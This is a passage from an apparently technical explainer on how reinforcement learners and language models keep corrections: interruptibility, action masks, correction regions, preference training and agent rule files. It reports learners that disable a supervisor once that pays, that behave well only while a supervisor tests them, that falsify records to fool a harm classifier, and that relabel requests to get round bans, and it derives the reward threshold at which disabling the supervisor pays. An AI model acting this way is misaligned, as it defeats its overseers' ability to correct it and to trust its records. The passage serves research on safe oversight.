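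If the supervisor brings the water, and the learner keeps the reward for its own task and also receives the thanks, violating always earns more than serving. If the learner keeps that reward but receives no thanks, violating earns more when $r_o$ exceeds 3. If the episode ends and the learner receives nothing, violating never earns more, because serving earns 3 and later rewards cannot be negative.

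The program can end the learner's episode and still have the supervisor bring the thirsty person water. Learners trained this way made between 1 and 2.5 mistakes in total, by Balogh's discounted count, and committed no violations even when their own task earned a reward of 4. When the supervisor only corrected their mistakes, learners did not learn to serve the water.

Balogh computed the training updates from a complete model of the world, so the learner did not have to discover by trial that serving was better. Having to discover the better action by trial can be a serious obstacle. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes language models that rarely switched to a better action before reinforcement learning, and switched even more rarely afterwards. Ending the episode gives the refund assistant evidence against approving but no example of asking. The supervisor's replacement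 action provides that example, so there is good reason to record it, provided the program credits the reward to "ask" and not to "approve".

### When disabling the supervisor pays

Balogh also gives the learner an action that disables the supervisor. The action takes one step, and the learner can then work on its own task forever without interruption.

The decisive moment is a request with one step left, when serving and disabling both use up the current step. Serving earns $R$, but it also leaves the learner with later requests to serve, each of which replaces a step of its own work, worth $r_o$, with $R$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ and a request probability of $p = 0.5$, the discounted number of later services is

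$$S = \frac{\gamma^3 p}{1 - \gamma + \gamma p - \gamma^3 p} \approx 4.45.$$

Disabling the supervisor pays if what the learner saves on those services, $S(r_o - R)$, exceeds the $R$ it gives up now. Rearranging gives Balogh's threshold:

$$\frac{R}{r_o} < \frac{S}{1+S} = \frac{\gamma^3 p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p} \approx 0.8165.$$

With thanks worth 3, the learner gets more reward by disabling the supervisor once its own task earns more than about 3.67 per step. In simulations with $r_o = 6$, learners whose episodes ended after a violation frequently disabled the supervisor in all five runs. Ending episodes taught them to serve, but it also gave them a reason to disable the supervisor. Learners that the supervisor only corrected almost never disabled it, because it was doing their work for them.

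The threshold of 0.8165 applies only to this world, with two people, clean water and a switch that always works and takes a single step. A switch that took more steps would lower the threshold. A learner that discounted future reward less would raise it. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, so does the threshold, and serving then has to earn as much reward as the learner's own work. Balogh's veto on harmful actions doesn't help here, because it covers harm to the thirsty people but not to the supervisor.

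### Algorithms that ignore the supervisor

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out. Whether a learner responds to such an incentive depends on its training algorithm.

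They call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The standard algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa differ on this because of one term. Both move their estimate for an action towards its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{executed}}).$$

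If a supervisor replaces the action in the next state $s'$, Sarsa updates using the value of the replacement, so states where interruptions reduce the return lose value. Q-learning updates using the value of the best action in $s'$, whether or not the supervisor would allow it.

In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, a learner can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 per step, or move on and earn 1 per step. After it moves, a supervisor forces it at least half the time to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, while moving is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 with them. Q-learning learns to move because it learns the value without interruptions, whereas Sarsa learns the value with them and so learns to stay. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the learner's own policy, even if the supervisor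 forced a different one.

Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the analysis to any rule, including a mask, that changes actions between the policy and the environment. The paper distinguishes two ways a learner can get around such a rule. The learner can move to states where the rule restricts it less, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch, or it can adjust its policy so that the rule doesn't apply in the current state.

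Their main experiment lets the learner choose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in each. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, forces it to abort with a penalty of 3. The environment reverses the learner's choice 10% of the time. The table gives the policies that the algorithms learned in all 100 runs, with the average reward implied by these rules.

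| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, repaired Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | behaves | exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. Because they select only on that total, they can find any policy that gets past the supervisor, including one that behaves well only during the test. Ordinary Sarsa avoids the supervised state but doesn't learn to pass the test. Langlois and Everitt argue that the worst performers may be the best to have, since their repeated failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

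Ignoring the supervisor has a drawback, though. In two small grid worlds, Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made most of their later actions random, while the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The algorithms treat a supervisor overriding an action and a drink scrambling it as the same kind of event. The designer can separate them by choosing which action the program records. If it records the action the policy chose before the whisky scrambled it, Q-learning treats the scrambling as part of the world and learns to avoid the drink.

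The same choice matters for corrections. If the program records the outcome of the supervisor's question under "ask", Q-learning updates its estimate of the value of asking. If the program records it under "approve", the assistant gets the replacement's reward for a blocked attempt, as in the fourth row of the first table.

Many current systems use policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which these results don't cover. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. When a mask is applied in both sampling and updates, the reward that training improves includes any reduction the mask causes in later states, so the learner has an incentive to avoid those states.

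### Why the proof does not cover a permanent ban

The proofs for Q-learning require the learner to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let interruptions fail at random, with a probability that shrinks over time but never reaches zero. In one of their schedules, the interruption on the $n$-th visit to a state fails with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. A learner that attempted the forbidden action on every visit would execute it about 200 times in the first 10,000 visits.

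A never-repeat guarantee rules out the repeated trials that Q-learning's convergence theorem requires. Once the assistant is barred from approving claims without a receipt, it collects no more data on those approvals, and tabular Q-learning keeps the estimate of their value that it had at the time of the ban. It may still use that estimate to value earlier states, as if the approvals were allowed, but the theorem no longer ensures that its estimates are right. In a neural network, updates for other situations can also change the estimate.

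### A lander that stays off the ground

A learner can avoid corrections without getting around the supervisor, by not attempting the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method, RLIF, gives a reward of −1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise. The lander trained with RLIF avoided interventions by staying away from the ground.

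Their explanation also applies to masks. If it is possible to avoid every intervention, a policy does so exactly when it never takes an action that triggers an intervention or may lead to a state where one is unavoidable. Avoiding interventions perfectly is therefore equivalent to obeying a mask that excludes those actions. Neither determines which of the remaining actions the learner should take, so both hovering and landing are acceptable.

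RLIF chooses among these policies by favouring randomness. Pronovost and colleagues propose an alternative, RIFT, which adds KL regularisation towards an earlier policy, usually one trained on demonstrations of the task. In the refund shop, where the supervisor objects only to approving, RLIF would in the limit ask and refuse with probability 0.5 each. RIFT would ask with probability 0.731 and refuse with probability 0.269, the same probabilities that a mask gives when applied to the original policy.

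With RIFT, the lander learned to land. RIFT also did better in two simulated walking tasks. Its advantage was largest when the earlier policy was good and the supervisor intervened only for serious errors. When the supervisor intervened for almost any action worse than the best one, RLIF did well too, because few policies could avoid interventions without doing the task.

RIFT depends on what the earlier policy contains. When the researchers used a policy trained only to avoid interventions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT barely changed its success rate. All the supervisors were programs, so the experiments don't show how well either method works with real people. The learners also had no reward for the task. A refund assistant that is rewarded for asking has a reason to do more than avoid correction, although it may still pass difficult customers to a colleague if dealing with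 them leads to penalties.

### Avoiding the mistake or avoiding the correction

When a corrected action is excluded outright, the policy gains nothing by attempting it, as long as the program doesn't credit blocked attempts. But the policy can still gain by reaching a state where the exclusion no longer applies.

Suppose approving is worth 7 to the refund assistant and asking is worth 1, and the table bans approvals for requests logged as "no receipt". The assistant can relabel the request as "receipt lost", which has no entry in the table. Relabelling has a reward of −1 and takes a step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth $0.9 \times 7 - 1 = 5.3$. Sarsa and masked PPO would both favour relabelling over asking. Q-learning would too if its updates used the mask, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend.

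If plain Q-learning's estimate for approving is still 7 when the ban takes effect, the learner does not get around the ban by relabelling. The inaccurate estimate makes it value approving under the original label above relabelling, so it tries to approve and the mask makes it ask instead.

Adding a large penalty to the block, as Abel and colleagues do, can undo this. The estimate for approving under the original label then falls far below 1. Relabelling, worth 5.3, is now the best option, ahead of asking, worth 1, so even plain Q-learning learns to relabel. The penalty stops the assistant from proposing the banned action under its original label but gives it a reason to get around the ban by relabelling.

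A stored table reduces the gain from disabling the supervisor. In the refund shop, the existing bans would stay in force and the assistant would escape only future corrections, whereas in the water world the learner would escape interruptions altogether. The designer can also ban disabling the supervisor, but the ban covers only the methods that someone has thought of. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a kill switch is easy, and that the difficulty lies in training a learner that doesn't learn to avoid its use.

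Balogh tested one such route by adding an action, hiding, that falsified the record of what happened to the thirsty person. Both learners had a veto that blocked actions they had learned to classify as harmful. One learned the classification from reports, which always described hiding as harmless. It hid on almost every step and caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported rate was zero. The other learned from the person's actual condition. It classified hiding as harmful wherever hiding would leave a request unserved, and its harm stayed at the unavoidable level. Balogh acknowledges that this protection would fail if the learner could also fake the person's relief.

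## When two situations or two actions count as the same

The never-repeat guarantee only works if the program recognises a repeat. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund up to £10 without a receipt and nothing above that. A customer asks for £40 back without a receipt, the assistant approves, and the supervisor marks the approval as wrong. Later, other customers without receipts ask for £40, £45, £100 and £8. The supervisor would want the program to block the first three approvals and allow the last, but the program can't infer this from a bare "no" to the original £40 refund.

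The designer's definition of "the same" affects how often the program lets a forbidden action through (a missed block) or forbids an acceptable one (a false block).

### Matching, measuring, learning and declaring

| What counts as the same | £40 | £45 | £100 | £8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Shop's policy) | block | block | block | allow |
| Identical record, including the customer's name | allow | allow | allow | allow |
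| Sum within £5 of the corrected one | block | block | allow | allow |
| Sum within £60 of the corrected one | block | block | block | block |
| Declared category: no receipt | block | block | block | block |
| Declared category: no receipt and over £10 | block | block | block | allow |

Exact matching causes no false blocks as long as the correction was right and the record contains everything relevant. But it misses every forbidden case that differs in any detail, even an irrelevant one such as the customer's name.

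Counting situations within a set distance of the correction as the same covers similar cases, but no radius fits this policy. The radius must be at least £60 to reach £100 from a correction at £40, and it then also blocks every sum down to zero. If the distance combines several quantities, the designer must also decide how many pounds of difference count as much as one day's difference in the time since purchase.

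A learned classifier may both miss forbidden actions and block acceptable ones, as the learned shields described earlier do, and its designer can't tell in advance where it will make these errors. Even a good classifier can block more acceptable actions than forbidden ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed refunds are forbidden, and the classifier misses 1% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It then misses one forbidden refund and blocks 198 acceptable ones, so two thirds of the refunds it blocks are acceptable.

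A declared abstraction is a person's written description of which details matter. The program reduces each situation to those details and looks up the result in the table. If the description is right, one correction applies to every situation with the same details. But if the description omits the £10 limit, the program also blocks small refunds.

None of these criteria helps if the program lacks the relevant fact. If a customer shows a paper receipt and the clerk forgets to scan it, the assistant's record is identical to that of a customer who has no receipt. Any rule that depends only on the record must treat both customers alike, so it either wrongly blocks the customer with the receipt or fails to block the one without. The remedy is to get more information, for example by asking the clerk.

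Actions raise the same problem. If the table bans "approve refund", the assistant may still be able to send a voucher for the full amount. A language model can also often word a banned command in other ways.

### Why continuous quantities need regions

Suppose the assistant now chooses what fraction of the price to return as store credit, anywhere from 0 to 1. Its policy is a probability density $p$, and the probability of an interval is the area under $p$ over that interval. A single point has no area:

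$$\Pr(A = 0.8) = \int_{0.8}^{0.8} p(a)\, da = 0.$$

If the supervisor corrects an action of 0.8 and the program bans exactly that number, the policy's behaviour doesn't change, because it can still choose 0.799. The table does guarantee that the policy never repeats 0.8, but an exact repeat would be extremely rare even without the table, and is possible only because computers store numbers to limited precision. Continuous states cause the same failure, which is why the table made no difference in the driving simulator.

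The program therefore has to exclude a region around each corrected pair $(s_i, a_i)$, such as every pair within a distance $\delta$ of it. This region includes the corrected pair itself, so the original guarantee still holds. Excluding regions also limits the number of corrections, because each new corrected pair must be more than $\delta$ away from all the earlier ones.

The limit on the number of corrections can be calculated by rescaling every quantity to run from 0 to 1 and defining the distance between two situation-action pairs as the largest difference in any one quantity. With a radius of $\delta = 0.05$, dividing each range into 20 equal parts creates cells in which any two pairs are at most 0.05 apart, so each cell needs at most one correction. One quantity needs at most 20 corrections, but ten quantities may need $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. A larger radius lowers this number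 but causes more false blocks.

### A region around the supervisor's action

If the supervisor supplies a better action, the program can use it to decide how large the region should be. CLIC, the method by Li and colleagues that infers a set of acceptable actions from each correction, does this for robots. If the robot chose $a^r$ and the person replaced it with $a^h$, the allowed actions form a ball around the person's action:

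$$\{a : \|a - a^h\| \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\|a^r - a^h\|\}.$$

Suppose the assistant offers a credit of 0.8 of the price and the supervisor changes it to 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the radius is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the allowed interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7, or from 0 to 0.7 because credit can't be negative. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the interval shrinks to the supervisor's exact action. The paper also permits $\varepsilon = 0$, but the rejected 0.8 would then lie on the boundary and count as allowed.

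If the supervisor would accept at most 0.4, this interval still contains many unacceptable offers, which later corrections have to remove. If the assistant next offers 0.6 and the supervisor again changes it to 0.3, the new interval runs from 0.06 to 0.54, and only offers in both intervals remain. Li and colleagues prove that repeated corrections eventually leave only acceptable actions under certain conditions, including that every ball contains an acceptable action. The proof covers only repeated corrections in exactly the same state, which they acknowledge are unlikely in a continuous world. In practice, they rely on the neural network to apply each correction to similar states.

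The ball works poorly when a correction gives only a direction. If the supervisor says "less", the program might record a small step from 0.8 to 0.7. The ball then runs from 0.62 to 0.78 and excludes 0.3, the right action. For these corrections, CLIC has a second version that allows a cone of actions in the indicated direction, here everything up to 0.78. In four simulated tasks with directional corrections, the cone version succeeded 93% of the time and the ball version never succeeded.

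CLIC trains the policy towards these sets but does not enforce them. Training replaces the ball's sharp edge with a gradual one, using the function $\sigma((\text{radius} - \text{distance})/T)$. With $T = 0.1$, the supervisor's action of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.98 and the rejected action of 0.8 gets 0.27. The training target is the current policy multiplied by these weights. An update that reached this target exactly would make 0.8 about 3.7 times less likely relative to 0.3, the same as a soft penalty of 1.3 with $\tau = 1$. Repeated updates make the rejected action less and less likely but never exclude it.

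In the simulations, a scripted teacher intervened when the robot's action differed from its own by more than 0.2, so the experiment used a distance to define a mistake. When the corrections were accurate, the ball version succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 96% for a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and here learned to copy the teacher's actions. When the researchers added random noise to the corrections, the ball version still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the diffusion policy fell to 34%. In a test with ten starting positions, a real robot had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. The cone version succeeded in 80% of the hardest cases and the diffusion policy in 30%. None of these figures measures how often either method repeated a corrected action.

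Many robots choose a chunk of actions at once. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends CLIC to chunks by giving each action its own ball. A chunk is in the allowed set only if all its actions are in their balls. During training, the program generates chunks from the current policy, replaces any action outside its ball with the person's action, and trains the policy on the result. This enforces the sets on the training examples, but still not on the robot's actions after training.

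In simulation, this method's average success rate was 92% with accurate corrections and 87% with noisy ones, compared with 88% and 71% for an ordinary diffusion policy. On the hard version of the real T-shaped task, it succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, against 23 for the ordinary policy. Ball size made little difference within a wide range. With noisy corrections, very small balls could exclude the best action, and the policy learned too little from very large ones. The method can't use directional corrections.

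### Different tolerances for different quantities

A ball allows the same deviation in every direction, but a supervisor may want a robot's hand placed to the millimetre and hardly care where its elbow is. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) estimates these tolerances from the corrections.

In their system, a large pretrained model proposes a chunk of robot actions and a small network adjusts it. A separate model learns from past corrections how a person would change each proposal. For each of the $D$ numbers in the chunk, it predicts a corrected value $\hat a_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which is small where people correct consistently. The distance between an action and the predicted correction is

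$$\rho = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Training then maximises the action's value while keeping $\rho$ below a fixed limit, using a learned multiplier for each state. If one joint has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another 0.3, the same deviation counts nine times as much for the first joint as for the second. In a task where the robot plugs in a phone charger, the spread of the corrections differed about threefold between the arm's joints.

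BEE succeeded in an average of 91% of trials across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 58% for the closest earlier method given the same amount of robot data. It raised success at hanging up a snack bag from zero to 85%. An otherwise identical version with equal tolerances did just as well with the charger but much worse with the snack bag, so the varying tolerances seem to matter on harder tasks.

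However, people's corrections can vary for reasons other than indifference. If some of the shop's customers have receipts that the assistant can't see, the supervisor will correct some offers to full credit and others to none. BEE's formula would treat this variation as indifference to the amount and loosen the constraint on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted uncertainty is also less reliable where corrections are sparse. The constraint is also soft and applies only during training, not when the finished robot runs.

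### Enforcing a region

To enforce a region, the program needs a mask for continuous actions. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three.

The distributional mask sets the policy's density to zero outside the allowed set and rescales the rest, just as the table does with separate actions. The ray mask instead moves every action towards the centre $c$ of the allowed set:

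$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{allowed}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c),$$

where the two $\lambda$ values are the distances from the centre to the edge of the allowed set and to the edge of the whole action space, in the direction of $a$. If the assistant may offer anything from 0 to 0.7, the centre is 0.35. An offer of 0.8 becomes 0.59, and an offer of 1 becomes 0.7. Offers that were already allowed can also change, so 0.5 becomes 0.43. The third method, the generator mask, lets the policy choose a point in a box and converts it into an allowed action with a linear formula.

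All three masks guarantee that the executed action is in the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues compared them with plain PPO and with a program that replaced forbidden actions with random allowed ones. In a navigation task, average returns were between −20 and 19 with the masks, −60 with replacement and −71 with plain PPO. In two quadrotor tasks, replacement did about as well as the masks. The distributional mask was too slow for a simulated walker with six action dimensions, where it took about 170 times as long as plain PPO, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask.

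These masks need an allowed set that is known and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Banning corrected actions usually leaves a set that is not convex. If the program excludes offers between 0.75 and 0.85, for example, the allowed offers lie in two separate intervals, and these masks cannot represent both. If the excluded region is small, the program can instead redraw until it gets an allowed action.

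A CLIC ball is convex, so a program could enforce it with the ray mask. But a correction from 0.8 to 0.3 would then ban everything above 0.7, including offers the supervisor has never seen. Excluding that whole range is reasonable as a training target, but it is a lot to infer from one correction.

### Grouping actions by their consequences

A refund and a voucher for the same amount look different in the shop's records but cost the shop the same. A safety critic can treat them alike because it predicts an action's consequences. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains such a critic to estimate the risk of a later failure, such as a robot falling over or dropping an object, and masks every action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

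The critic needs examples of failures to learn to predict them, so it trains in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulation. The program then uses the critic to restrict learning on the real task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a robotic hand, this led to faster learning and substantially fewer failures than standard methods.

Some missed blocks occur because the estimate discounts distant failures. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action certain to cause a failure 20 steps later has an estimated risk of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so a threshold of 0.15 would not block it. False blocks can occur because the risk depends on what the policy does next. If the training data come from a reckless policy, even a careful action appears dangerous, because reckless actions usually followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this problem by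 training the critic on data from a policy that the critic already restricts.

A critic also learns to recognise only the failures recorded in its training signal. If the supervisor objects to a refusal because it was rude, but the signal covers only lost money, the critic won't block the next rude refusal. An agent may learn to exploit the actions that the critic wrongly allows, as one did with the learned Atari blocker.

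### Narrowing down the rule

A correction can rule out far more if the designer can list the rules that the supervisor might be following. Suppose the shop's limit for refunds without a receipt is a whole number of pounds from 0 to 63, which gives $N = 64$ candidate rules. For each request, the assistant approves if more than half of the remaining candidates permit it. Whenever this turns out to be a mistake, at least half of the candidates were wrong too, and the program deletes them. After $m$ mistakes, at most $N/2^m$ candidates remain. The right rule is always among them, so

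$$\frac{N}{2^m} \ge 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m \le \log_2 N = 6.$$

This is the halving algorithm, which gives the logarithmic limit mentioned earlier for a finite set of candidates. It assumes that the right rule is among the candidates and that the supervisor never makes a mistake, since one wrong correction can permanently delete the right rule.

It also assumes that the program receives corrections for both kinds of error. A supervisor who reviews approved refunds will notice one that should have been blocked, but perhaps nobody will notice that the assistant refused an acceptable request. If only approvals are corrected, the assistant could approve a refund whenever at least one remaining candidate permits it. It would then never wrongly block a refund, but each correction might eliminate only one candidate, so the maximum number of mistakes rises from 6 to 63. If it instead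 approved only when all remaining candidates permit the refund, it would refuse every refund, because one candidate has a limit of zero, and it would never be corrected.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, apply a similar idea to infinitely many candidate rules. Their robots use model predictive control (MPC), which means that they plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. A plan $\xi$ is safe if

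$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1 \phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r \phi_r(\xi) \le 0.$$

The designer chooses the features $\phi$, which are measurable properties of the plan, and the robot must learn the $r$ weights $\theta$. The robot looks for the plan $\xi$ that minimises $J(\xi) - \gamma \ln(-g_\theta(\xi))$, where $J$ is the task objective. The logarithm keeps the plan within the limit, as in the method of Chen and colleagues.

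When a plan looks dangerous, the person gives a direction such as "left" without saying how far. The method assumes that, under the right weights, moving in this direction would on average lower the total above. It also assumes that people intervene while the plan is still within the true limit, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. Each assumption gives a linear inequality on the weights, so every correction rules out some of the possible constraints.

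The robot always uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space. The cut from the next correction passes through this point, which ensures that at most a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the volume is left. If the acceptable weights contain a ball of radius $\rho$, whose volume is $\tau_r \rho^r$, correct cuts never remove any of it. Xie and colleagues conclude that the robot will find acceptable weights within

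$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(\tau_r \rho^r / \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\bigr)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

corrections, where $\Theta_0$ is the initial space of weights.

The paper's pendulum example has two weights, an initial space that is a square with sides of 8, and a $\rho$ of 0.02. The square has about 51,000 times the area of the target, and each correction removes at least half of the remaining area, so 16 corrections are enough. (The paper gives 17.28, which is the result without the factor $\pi$ in the target's area.) This limit matches that of the halving algorithm with 51,000 candidates, but the limit is looser with more weights. For a simulated arm with five weights, each correction is certain to remove only a fifth of the remaining space, and the formula gives 69 corrections where halving would give about 22.

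The simulations needed fewer than the formula allows, about 12 on average for the pendulum and 25 to 30 for the arm. A comparison method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240 for the pendulum.

A second theorem covers the case in which the right weights lie outside the initial space. The remaining space then shrinks towards the edge of the initial space. If a point in the interior survived every cut, each cut would also keep the right weights and everything on the straight lines between them and that point. A region with positive volume would then survive inside the initial space, which is impossible because the remaining volume shrinks to zero.

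The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many corrections. In practice, the program reports a failure if the weights are very close to the edge of the space after $K - 1$ corrections, so it could report one even when the right weights are just inside the edge. The argument also assumes that some weights outside the space are right. The program can therefore detect that the designer's range of weights was too narrow, but the argument does not cover features that can't express the person's rule at all.

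Fifteen people tested the method. In two simulated games, flying a drone through a gate and moving a robot arm through a slot, they succeeded in 89% of trials, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. With a real arm that poured water while moving, they succeeded in 84%, with about seven corrections. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures in these studies mainly to mistaken corrections, which ruled out the right weights.

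Unlike CLIC, this method enforces what it has learned, because the planner keeps every plan within the current limit. But that limit is an estimate. The robot may need several corrections in the same place before the limit is right there, and the limit may stay wrong where nobody has corrected the robot. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so people corrected the drone mostly near the top edge, and the learned limit matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone would fail if a target were below the gate.

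## Language models: training, instructions and bans

For a language model, the state is the whole context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of any software the model has used. It grows with every word and differs between almost any two conversations, so exactly the same state almost never comes up twice.

The action can be a token, a complete answer or a tool call, which is a command the model writes for other software to carry out. Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with a language model that pays refunds by calling a tool named `approve_refund`. Banning the token "refund" would also stop the model from explaining the shop's refund policy. Banning one complete answer would achieve very little, because an answer with two possible wordings in each of ten places has 1,024 versions. The tool call most closely matches the old assistant's "approve",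 because the model cannot pay a refund without it.

A developer can make a correction last by training the model on it, by adding it to the text the model reads, or by enforcing it in software outside the model.

### Training on a rejected answer

Preference methods learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one chosen ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). A supervisor who rewrites the model's answer supplies such a pair, with the rewrite as $y_w$ and the original as $y_l$. As *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) explains, the original approach first trains a reward model on these pairs and then trains the language model to increase that reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does both in one stage.

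DPO starts from the optimum under KL regularisation, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, divided by $Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when people compare them. If the probability that people choose $y_w$ is $\sigma$ of the difference in reward, the training loss for one pair is

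$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\tau \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It never reaches zero in a finite amount of training, so the model can still produce the rejected answer.

The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the supervisor prefers asking for proof to approving. A policy that approves 5% of requests, asks for proof in 45% and refuses 50% is nine times as likely to ask as to approve. A policy that approves 1%, asks in 10% and refuses 89% is ten times as likely to ask as to approve. The second policy therefore has the lower loss, although it refuses far more requests and asks for proof less often than the old refund assistant, which asked in 24.5% of cases.

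### Where the lost probability goes

*DPO-Shift* (2025) describes how training on a chosen and a rejected answer that are similar often lowers the probability of both, which shifts probability to answers that are neither. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the use of the logarithm of each answer's probability, which gives the rejected answer too much influence. Lowering the rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 improves the margin between the two answers as much as raising the chosen answer's from 0.3 to 0.6.

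According to *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), when a softmax policy is updated to lower the probability of a wrong token, the score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most, which researchers call the squeezing effect.

Five gradient steps of size 1 on the refund assistant's three scores, each lowering the log-probability of approving, reduce the probability of approving from 0.665 to 0.007. They also raise the probability of asking to 0.954 and lower that of refusing from 0.090 to 0.039, although only approving was penalised. Masking approving instead would have left asking at 0.731 and refusing at 0.269.

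In this example, the action that gains most from the correction happens to be the right one. But if the model's second choice were to send a voucher for the full amount, the same correction would mostly teach it to send vouchers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can shift probability to other non-preferred answers, especially those that were already likely. In the paper's training run, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but a third answer that was also unwanted became more likely too.

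*Rethinking DPO* says that the lost probability goes to out-of-distribution answers. The two accounts seem opposed, but they are compatible if those answers are missing from the training pairs but already likely under the model. Similarity also affects which answers gain probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update in favour of one answer also made answers with a similar meaning more likely and hardly affected unrelated ones.

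*SPS* (2026) also reports the squeezing effect in reinforcement learning with GRPO. Penalising a token that is already very unlikely barely changes its probability but still moves probability towards the dominant token. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens the updates once a rejected answer has become very unlikely. This protects the other answers but no longer pushes the rejected one's probability towards zero.

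### Rules in the context

A correction added to the context takes effect at once. Developers routinely add corrections this way for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code. Many of these agents load a file of written rules, such as CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, collected 679 such files from GitHub and tested how rules affect one agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks were 58 real software bugs that the agent had fixed in one or two of three earlier attempts. The agent fixed 50.0% without rules, and 63.8% with either a set of carefully written rules or rule files drawn at random. Rules for the wrong kind of programming and files with shuffled sentences also helped, but less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the presence of rules makes the agent more careful, regardless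 of their content.

The evidence for any benefit is weak. No rule file did significantly better than having no rules, so the paper relies on all seven having done better, which would happen by chance with probability 0.008. That calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, but they all use the same no-rule run. In the paper's second experiment, on the same tasks, the agent without rules averaged 60.3% over three runs, higher than four of the seven rule files had scored.

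The title comes from another experiment, in which the researchers removed one rule at a time from a set of 18 and tested the agent on 35 tasks. The success rate fell by more than five points when they removed any of three rules, all prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four positive instructions, such as to follow the existing code style, raised it by more than five points. The other 11 rules made little difference. The pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five, and only one of the 18 effects was significant by itself. One of the three helpful rules prohibited installing new dependencies, but when it was the agent's only rule, the agent failed four of 17 tasks that it usually solved.

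The study measured whether the agent fixed the bug but not whether it obeyed the rules, which is the larger gap for corrections. A prohibition can improve the average result even if the agent often breaks it.

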